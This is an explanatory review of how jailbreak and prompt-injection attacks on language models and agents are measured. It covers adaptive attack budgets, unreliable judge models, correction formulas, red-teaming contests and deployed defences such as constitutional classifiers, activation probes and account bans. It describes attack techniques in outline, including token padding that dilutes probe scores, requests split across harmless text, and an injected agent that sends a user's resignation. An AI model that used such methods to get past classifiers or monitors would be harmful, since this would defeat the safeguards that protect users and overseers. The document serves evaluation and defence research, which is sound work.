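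The resources needed were not much of an obstacle in most of these tests. Across the models and defences that Nasr and colleagues tested on AgentDojo, the median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. The objection about resources is stronger for their reinforcement-learning attacks, including the one on circuit breakers. Those attacks used at least 160 replies per request, and the study gives no exact figures for the total resources they required.

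A small attack budget can also make a defence look stronger than it is. The attacker trained against Data Sentinel did badly at first, then found a few prompts that partly worked and improved very quickly. A test that ended early would have missed the improvement.

Even when a defence is judged by how much effort an attack takes, it still has to be tested against many attacks, because an attacker can choose whichever takes the least. On Qwen3-4B, for example, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that handwritten templates succeeded on most requests with little effort, while GCG succeeded on only a minority. Making GCG take even more effort would not have made that model safer, because attackers could still have used the templates.

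Long attacks can separate strong defences from weak ones, and the evidence doesn't support the worry that an unlimited budget would defeat every defence and make the test uninformative. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran adaptive attacks of 500 rounds to make models disclose protected information. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own behaviour held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed. An output filter prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. This success may not carry over to jailbreaks, because recognising protected information in an output is probably easier than recognising harmful advice.

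More recent models also resist attacks better when attack budgets are moderate. Hofer and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the 12-defence study, adapted TAP to prompt injection on AgentDojo. The attack succeeded 45% of the time on the small open model Qwen3-4B but only about 5% of the time on GPT-5. The rate on GPT-5 rose to 30% when they ran the attack four times and counted any success.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, measured how much the budget and the attacker's ability matter. Their attack runs 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and their best attempts. Each agent can test 20 injections per scenario, 320 in total. The goal is always a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, so the target can't resist simply by recognising harm. For Google's models, the researchers turned off all protection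 outside the model.

With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the share of 100 scenarios in which each target resisted every attempt was as follows:

| Target | After 150 attempts | After 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |

Roughly doubling the budget more than doubled the number of successful attacks on Gemini 4 Argon, from 13 to 34. Defences outside the model may help considerably. In a separate test, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with its usual outside defences turned on and succeeded in only six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. But that test used a weaker attacker and only 25 queries per scenario, so it doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the defences.

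The attacker's ability mattered even more than the budget. Kurakin and colleagues also attacked Gemini 4 Argon with six weaker models, using the same method and 150 attempts. Argon resisted in 97% to 100% of scenarios, so a developer who had only those attackers would have reported almost complete robustness. Other teams would struggle to check such a claim, because researchers keep the code or attacker models for most adaptive attacks private to prevent misuse.

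## Audits of how attack success is measured

To tell whether an attack on a language model succeeded, someone has to decide whether the reply is harmful. This is harder than scoring an attack on an image classifier, where the photograph has a known label and calling a cat a toaster is clearly an error. In most of the experiments described so far, another model made the decision. Rando and colleagues point out that even people find it hard if they aren't experts, since they may not know whether a set of dangerous instructions would work.

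Attacks also change the text the judge reads. A gibberish suffix can produce a garbled reply, a role-play can bury harmful content in a story, and a model with circuit breakers may trail off into nonsense. Developers usually validate judges on more ordinary replies. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing features of a reply, such as its style, could shift a judge's error rate by up to 24 percentage points.

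### False alarms and misses

A judge's *precision* is the share of flagged replies that are harmful. Its *recall* is the share of harmful replies that it flags. Low precision inflates an attack success rate, and low recall deflates it.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both for four judges on 596 replies from HarmBench's validation data, each labelled by three people. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, and the other three were small general-purpose models given a short instruction to grade the reply. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

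| Judge | Precision | Recall | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

People considered about 45% of these replies harmful. A study that used Qwen2.5-7B as its judge would have reported less than a fifth of that rate. Gao did not tune the instruction, so its wording may explain some of the misses. The test also did not include the large commercial models that many studies use as judges.

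Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, this turns 53% into 44%, which is nearly right. For Qwen2.5-7B, it slightly lowers a figure that was already far too low. Dividing by recall as well would correct for both false positives and false negatives, but measuring recall requires people to label replies that the judge did not flag.

### Human labels on replies to attacks

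The HarmBench classifier did well on data that its developers assembled to validate it. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested it and three other judges on new replies to attacks, with much worse results.

The study tested five attacks on four open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests. The attacks were repeated plain requests, GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N and GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that optimises a judge's score. StrongREJECT scored every reply. People then rated the replies that scored above 0.5, using a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The raters looked for willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the outside raters' labels and agreed with 95% of them.

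In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people considered only about 22% of the replies that StrongREJECT flagged harmful. The preprint gives this share as 78%, but its counts are 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones, and it reports that ratings become rarer towards the harmful end of the scale. It gives the total number of labels as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another. The larger number matches the sum of the two rounds of labelling and the abstract on the website of ICML, which accepted the paper. The 22% depends on how many replies came from each attack, so it is not a general estimate of StrongREJECT's precision.

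The researchers then tested the four other judges on 2,746 of these replies. Half the replies for each pairing of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier, which was 90% accurate in Gao's test, was right for only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. A different threshold would not have helped much. For the JailJudge judge on Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that a random harmful reply scored higher than a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack. Combining judges did not solve the problem either, because on some requests nearly all of them were wrong.

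The judges' "coin flip" accuracy applies to difficult cases. StrongREJECT had removed most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so accuracy over all replies would be much higher. The difficult cases still matter most for success rates, because an attack can count as successful if just one reply among thousands is flagged.

The audit labelled only replies that StrongREJECT scored above 0.5, so it measured StrongREJECT's false alarms but not its misses. A correction based on these labels can therefore only lower a success rate.

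Best-of-N's success rate was the most inflated. The attack tried each request up to 10,000 times, and each try was another chance for the judge to wrongly flag a reply as harmful. On Gemma-3-1B, it had the highest success rate of the five attacks before correction and the lowest after the rates were multiplied by the judge's precision. People's ratings of harmfulness also did not rise consistently as the attacks' searches progressed. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues suggest that the searches get past refusals without making the content more harmful, although looking only at flagged replies may have hidden an early rise.

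The audit did not include models with added defences, whose outputs could be even harder to judge. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* describes choosing a judge for IHO and reports that Llama Guard gave high harm scores to nonsense from models with circuit breakers, while Aegis counted empty replies as successful attacks.

### Correcting for false alarms

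Multiplying by precision treats each successful request as if the judge had flagged only one reply to it. If a judge with precision p flagged K replies to a request, the chance that at least one is harmful is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With p = 0.4 and K = 3, this probability is 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78. The uncorrected success rate counts this request as 1, and multiplying by precision counts it as 0.4. Averaging this probability over all requests gives a corrected success rate. The formula shows why Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

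The formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent and equally common on every request. Suppose instead that precision is 0.8 on half of the requests and 0 on the other half, where the model never complies. The average is still 0.4, but with three flagged replies per request, the expected success rate is about 50%, compared with the 78% given by the formula.

IHO's developers used this correction in their own human check. One of them labelled replies that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.8, without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. For Inpainting against circuit breakers, the labeller could check all 65 such replies. By the human labels, the attack succeeded on 7 of 60 requests (11.7%), compared with 22 (36.7%) by the judge's scores. The paper reports 32% for the same attack and model in its main results and doesn't explain the difference. IHO still had a clear lead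 over Inpainting after correction, but like the larger audit, this check could not detect successful attacks that the judge had missed.

Scores from a second judge cast more doubt on the size of that lead. Against circuit breakers, on the 40 requests left out of training, IHO led by 47 points with StrongREJECT but by only 10 (60% to 50%) with HarmBench's classifier. IHO may have exploited mistakes by StrongREJECT, the judge it trains against, or HarmBench's classifier may have labelled some of Inpainting's nonsense as harmful. Against LAT, IHO's lead was about the same with both judges, at 22 and 20 points.

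### The threshold for success

The IHO paper reports success rates at StrongREJECT thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8. The table shows how two defences changed the success rate on Llama-3-8B, with 512 tries on each of 60 requests. The figures in brackets are the share of an attack's successes that the defence removed. Here, PAIR made 512 separate first attempts for each request and did not revise them.

| Defence | Attack | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.8 |
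|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | GCG | 87% to 7% (92%) | 53% to 0% (100%) |
| | PAIR | 95% to 48% (49%) | 33% to 5% (85%) |
| | Best-of-N | 100% to 55% (45%) | 73% to 5% (93%) |
| | IHO | 100% to 100% (0%) | 73% to 62% (15%) |
| LAT | PAIR | 95% to 68% (28%) | 33% to 5% (85%) |
| | Best-of-N | 100% to 0% (100%) | 73% to 0% (100%) |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cut Best-of-N's success rate against circuit breakers from 55% to 5%, and IHO's from 100% to 62%. Circuit breakers appear to stop nearly all PAIR and Best-of-N attacks at the higher threshold, but only about half at the lower one.

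IHO uses a threshold of 0.8 because a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms. A higher threshold also excludes partly harmful replies, and nobody has counted how many harmful replies in these experiments scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Neither 0.5 nor 0.8 is clearly right, so a conclusion about transfer is safer if it holds at both.

Any single threshold also discards information. At a threshold of 0.5, four replies that each score 0.49 count as a failure, while one reply that scores 0.51 and three that score 0 count as a success. To avoid this, IHO's developers also used a measure that averages expected success over all thresholds and every number of tries up to the maximum. This measure gives the first set of replies 0.49 and the second 0.32. It still uses the judge's scores, so it does not remove the judge's errors.

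When a judge sorts replies into categories, the measured success rate depends on which categories count as a success. Across the seven models that Niloy and Rahaman tested, attacks succeeded 29.1% of the time if partly harmful replies counted, and 2.6% of the time if only fully harmful ones did.

### Unequal numbers of tries

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that one attack can look better than another because it was given more tries. Its main example is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, whose attack varied a model's randomness settings. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, but it sampled 392 replies per request and kept the most promising, while GCG got only one. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 replies would be about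 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the average success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. More randomness gave more requests a small chance of success, and repeated tries produced successes on those requests.

In one test, Llama 2 7B received 160 plain requests 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison that used the same requests and about as many tries, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on this model, and most stayed below 60%. The two tests used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a new attack should have to beat simple repetition.

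Some of the requests should not have been in the test. One was for an explanation of how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. The 83% therefore includes some answers that a well-aligned model could reasonably give.

If researchers have kept the score for every try, they can compare attacks at the same budget. Suppose an attack made m tries on a request and k of them succeeded. The chance that a random selection of n tries includes at least one success is

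$$1-\binom{m-k}{n}\bigg/\binom{m}{n}$$

The fraction is the chance that n tries drawn from the m are all failures. With m = 10, k = 2 and n = 3, there are 56 ways to choose three failures and 120 ways to choose any three tries, so the expected success is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The more common formula, 1 − (1 − k/m)ⁿ, gives 0.49, and the IHO paper shows that it is too low on average. The exact formula suits attacks such as Best-of-N, whose tries are independent. It suits PAIR and GCG less well, because their later prompts build on earlier ones, so a random selection of tries does not represent a shorter search.

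### How measurement can create or hide transfer

Even with equal budgets and the same judge, success rates can mislead if the judge makes different errors on different models. Let α be the true success rate with one reply per request, r the judge's recall and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is

$$r\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed at a true rate of 50% on each of two models and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. On the first model, the judge labels 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes. On the second, it labels 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes.

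Niloy and Rahaman found a similar effect in practice. Under the rule that had counted some refusals as successes, the attack success rate was 24 points higher on Llama-3.1-8B than on Llama-3-8B, but the gap was about one point when a model judged the responses. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which changing the judge reversed the order of two Claude models, whose attack success rates went from 24% and 40% to 64% and 36%.

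A defence can change the style of a model's replies so that the judge misses more successful attacks, which can distort tests of cross-attack transfer. Suppose a held-out attack succeeds on 60% of requests both before and after adversarial training, but the trained model adds so many warnings to its answers that the judge's recall falls from 90% to 30%. Ignoring false alarms, the measured success rate falls from 54% to 18%, so the defence seems to transfer even though the attack succeeds as often as before.

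False alarms can have the opposite effect and hide a defence's transfer to a held-out attack. Even if training stops the attack completely, rare false alarms over hundreds of tries can make it appear to succeed on many requests.

The number of tries affects the measured success rate even with a perfect judge. Suppose a defence cuts a held-out attack's chance of success per try from 2% to 0.2% on every request. With 10 tries, the success rate falls from 18% to 2%, so the defence removes 89% of the successes. With 1,000 tries, it falls from nearly 100% to 86%, a reduction of only 14%. If the training attack gets 10 tries and the held-out attack gets 1,000, robustness may appear not to transfer even if the defence weakened both attacks equally.

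Using the same judge to build and test a defence can also exaggerate its protection. Rando and colleagues describe the extreme case of a defence that runs the judge itself and blocks every reply the judge labels harmful. The measured attack success rate would be zero, however many harmful replies the judge missed. CHASE has a milder version of this problem because it used StrongREJECT both to reward its attacker and to measure the final results. Any kind of harmful reply that StrongREJECT tends to miss would have earned the attacker little reward and hardly affected those results.

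### What a trustworthy report must state

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable evaluation can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. Gao and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend several of the items below, and the rest follow from the problems above.

- **Judge.** The model, its instructions and the threshold, with results for at least one other threshold.
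- **Judge errors.** Precision and recall on human-labelled replies from the same experiment, separately for each attack and target model. The sample needs to include some replies that the judge did not flag.
- **Correction.** The success rate before and after correction for those errors, and the formula used.
- **Tries.** The number of prompts and replies each attack got per request, including any used to train the attacker, and whether success means one harmful reply among many or a harmful final reply.
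- **Baseline.** The success rate of plain requests repeated the same number of times, and of the same attacks on the undefended model.
- **Requests.** How many there were, where they came from and whether answering them would really be harmful. With 40 requests and a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 15 points either way.
- **Overlap.** The attacks, requests and judges that developers used to build or tune the defence, so that readers can tell what was held out.

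Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Readers usually cannot correct comparisons between such papers, because they would need a detailed record of each experiment. If researchers publish the score of every reply, others can at least recalculate the results for a different threshold or number of tries.

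## Human red-teaming and deployed systems

Tests of prompt injection avoid many of the problems with judges, because software can check whether an AI agent took the action an attacker wanted, such as sending an email. Nasr and colleagues used such a test to compare human attackers with an automated attack. AI companies have run similar tests on their own products, including some trained on generated attacks. They have also paid outsiders to try to break their safeguards.

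### A contest with more than 500 people

Alongside their automated attacks on 12 published defences, Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of the 40 challenges, an agent worked on a task from AgentDojo. Contestants wrote text for the agent to find in its data, watched its reasoning and actions, and tried again. Shorter injections scored more points, so contestants had a reason to keep going after they succeeded.

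At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios used in both the contest and the automated search attack. The search attack succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. But only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, or about two more scenarios, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search attack did.

The 100% figure is the success rate of the whole crowd, counted as one attacker with many tries. If 100 people each have an independent 3% chance of beating a challenge, at least one succeeds about 95% of the time. Pooled success shows that a working injection exists and that people can find it, but not that any particular person would. The pooled figure still matters to developers if attackers share what works. More runs per scenario would probably also have raised the search attack's success rate above 69%.

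The share of submissions that succeeded is harder to interpret. The table compares the same task with and without each defence on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Defence | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| MELON | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Protect AI | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| PromptGuard | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Spotlighting | 28.8% | 43.7% |

Across all models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence than without it in 17 of 30 comparisons. The defences are unlikely to have helped the attackers. Contestants who had found a working injection probably resubmitted shorter versions of it, which would raise the success rate, and they may have reused ideas from the undefended task. The differences between models are more informative. With a defence in place, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any version of GPT-5 or GPT-5 Mini.

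### Deployed agents trained on generated attacks

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes renewed attacks on Gemini 2.5 after Google trained it to resist prompt injection. The attacker wants the agent to pass on private data, such as a passport number. The attacker does not know the data or the user's conversation in advance, so a single injection has to work across many conversations.

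They used three attacks. The first was a version of TAP, the tree search in which an attacker model revises its prompts. The second was Actor-Critic, in which one model writes injections and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that the target will comply. The third was Beam Search, which adds random tokens and keeps those that raise this probability.

To build the training data, Shi and colleagues collected successful injections from all three attacks and had a model expand them into thousands more. They generated replies with a warning added to the prompt, then kept only those in which Gemini ignored the injection and did the user's task. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows how often each attack's best injection worked in test conversations, first on Gemini 2.0 without defences and then on Gemini 2.5.

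| Attack | Email tool | Calendar tool (left out of training) |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% to 53.6% | 100% to 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% to 40.8% | 96.8% to 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% to 4.2% | 98.6% to 0% |

All three attacks had contributed to the training data, so the test measures whether robustness carries over to new injections from the same attacks and to a new tool, not to held-out attacks. Robustness carried over to Beam Search's random tokens, but hardly at all to TAP's fluent text on the calendar tool. The two models differ in many ways besides the training, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability partly explains why the success of the fluent attacks fell less.

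A static evaluation gave a much better impression of Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, using five tools left out of training. The attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They acknowledge that this test alone would have led them to overestimate the new model's robustness.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar process for the agent in its Atlas browser, which can click and type on web pages. OpenAI trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning. Before settling on an injection, the attacker can try it in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see. The attacker found attacks that unfold over tens or hundreds of steps, including strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. In one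 demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. OpenAI's account shows that a learned attacker can find new weaknesses, but it gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how well the new version resists the next attacker. OpenAI's later work on GPT-Red reported gains on held-out tests.

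### Classifiers trained on synthetic data

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and train separate classifiers to block harmful exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind. A written "constitution" defines which content is harmful and which is acceptable, and a language model uses it to generate training examples. One classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the reply as the model writes it. Developers can cover a new threat by changing the constitution and generating new data.

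*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that got past this design. One spread a request across harmless-looking text, and the other made the model word its answer so that it looked innocent to anyone who hadn't seen the prompt. Anthropic's next design was an *exchange classifier*, which checks the reply together with the prompt. To save computation, later versions check every exchange with a lightweight classifier and send only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In the latest version, the lightweight classifier is a *linear probe*, which uses the model's own internal vectors.

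Red-teamers competing for bounties tried to find a single strategy that would get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Computation compared with the first system |
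|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 28% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5% |

The latest system clearly uses much less compute, but red-teamers found too few vulnerabilities to show that it is more robust than the two-stage system before it. If both systems had the same true rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. Even at the first system's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. The red-teamers also faced different questions and rewards in some rounds.

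No red-teamer in the bounty programme found a strategy that got either of the last two systems to answer all eight questions. However, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A contest may therefore fail to find a break because of who took part.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models and checked which evaded Anthropic's deployed classifier. An automated black-box attack by Davies and colleagues evaded it on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model, while many other jailbreaks almost never did.

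Jailbreaks don't always make a model's answers much worse, though developers had some reason to hope that any complicated enough to evade strong classifiers would. The attack by Davies and colleagues lowered the guarded models' scores on science tests by less than 5%. Averaged over 28 jailbreaks, the loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, a small model, but only 7.7% for the much more capable Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a frontier model less useful to an attacker.

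### Probes and unfamiliar inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones.

A simple probe gives each token a score and averages the scores, so harmless text can hide a harmful request. Suppose 10 harmful tokens score 10 each, 90 harmless tokens score −1 each, and the probe flags any average above zero. The average is 0.1, so the probe flags the prompt. If the attacker adds 900 harmless tokens, the average falls to −0.89 and the prompt passes. A probe that uses the highest score would flag both versions, but it would also be more likely to flag a long harmless document because of one misleading token. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise for further tests, a probe that averages scores over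 short windows of text and takes the highest average.

The table shows the share of attacks that each classifier missed. The new story prompts are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as narratives.

| Classifier | Long prompts | Known jailbreaks | New story prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe, short training data | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, with long training data | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
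| Selected probe, short training data | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts solved the problem of length but cost 22 times as much, while the selected probe did almost as well without it. Neither helped much with the story prompts. The probes caught nearly all known jailbreaks but missed more than a third of the story prompts, though they had trained on neither. The story prompts weren't even fully adaptive, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each one without feedback from the probe. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

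### What system cards add

Developers often publish a *system card*, a report of safety tests, when they release a model. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that prompt injection never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

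The slow rise suggests that some scenarios were much harder than others. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of succeeding, the rate would have passed 85% after ten attempts.

Later models improved on some of these tests. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model, reports the lowest attack success rate yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every reported prompt-injection test. Neither result shows how the models would fare against a new attacker, such as the agent swarm that adapted to Gemini 4 Argon.

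*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested jailbreaks on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. All three models resisted most attacks, and fixed disguises almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that repeatedly revised their prompts.

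### What a break costs

The developer of a deployed system can add other layers of defence, close accounts and change the system after a successful attack, so it matters how much effort each successful attack takes and how long it keeps working.

Combining defences can help even when each one is weak. TAP succeeded against Gemini 2.5 on the calendar tool 94.6% of the time when the model had only adversarial training. Adding a warning not to reveal private information cut this to 6.2%, although the warning would also interfere when a user wanted the agent to share such information. Combining defences helps most when they make different errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers.

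A safeguard can also reduce what an attacker gains. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes sending queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. These safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests but trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps a similar division, and organisations doing security or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos.

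Account bans make failed attempts expensive. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a ban with probability b. The chance that an account succeeds before it is banned is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,b}$$

If p is 1% and b is 5%, the chance of succeeding before a ban is about 17%, so an attacker needs six accounts on average. If another layer cuts p to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 51. Without bans, an attacker who kept trying with one account would eventually succeed in both cases. Bans are much less effective against attacks developed on other models, as with IHO.

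Fast patching shortens the time a successful attack stays useful. OpenAI uses attacks from its learned attacker, and techniques it sees outsiders using, to improve both training and its other safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 is a recent example of fast patching. In June 2026, Anthropic judged the model's cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 1 July, a jailbreak technique had led to US export controls, and Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. That figure does not measure how hard it is to find another technique.

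Patching a model doesn't always make the next successful attack harder to find. In Google's tests, TAP needed 4,320 queries to find its best calendar injection for Gemini 2.0 but only 2,160 for the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5, and the new injection worked almost as often.
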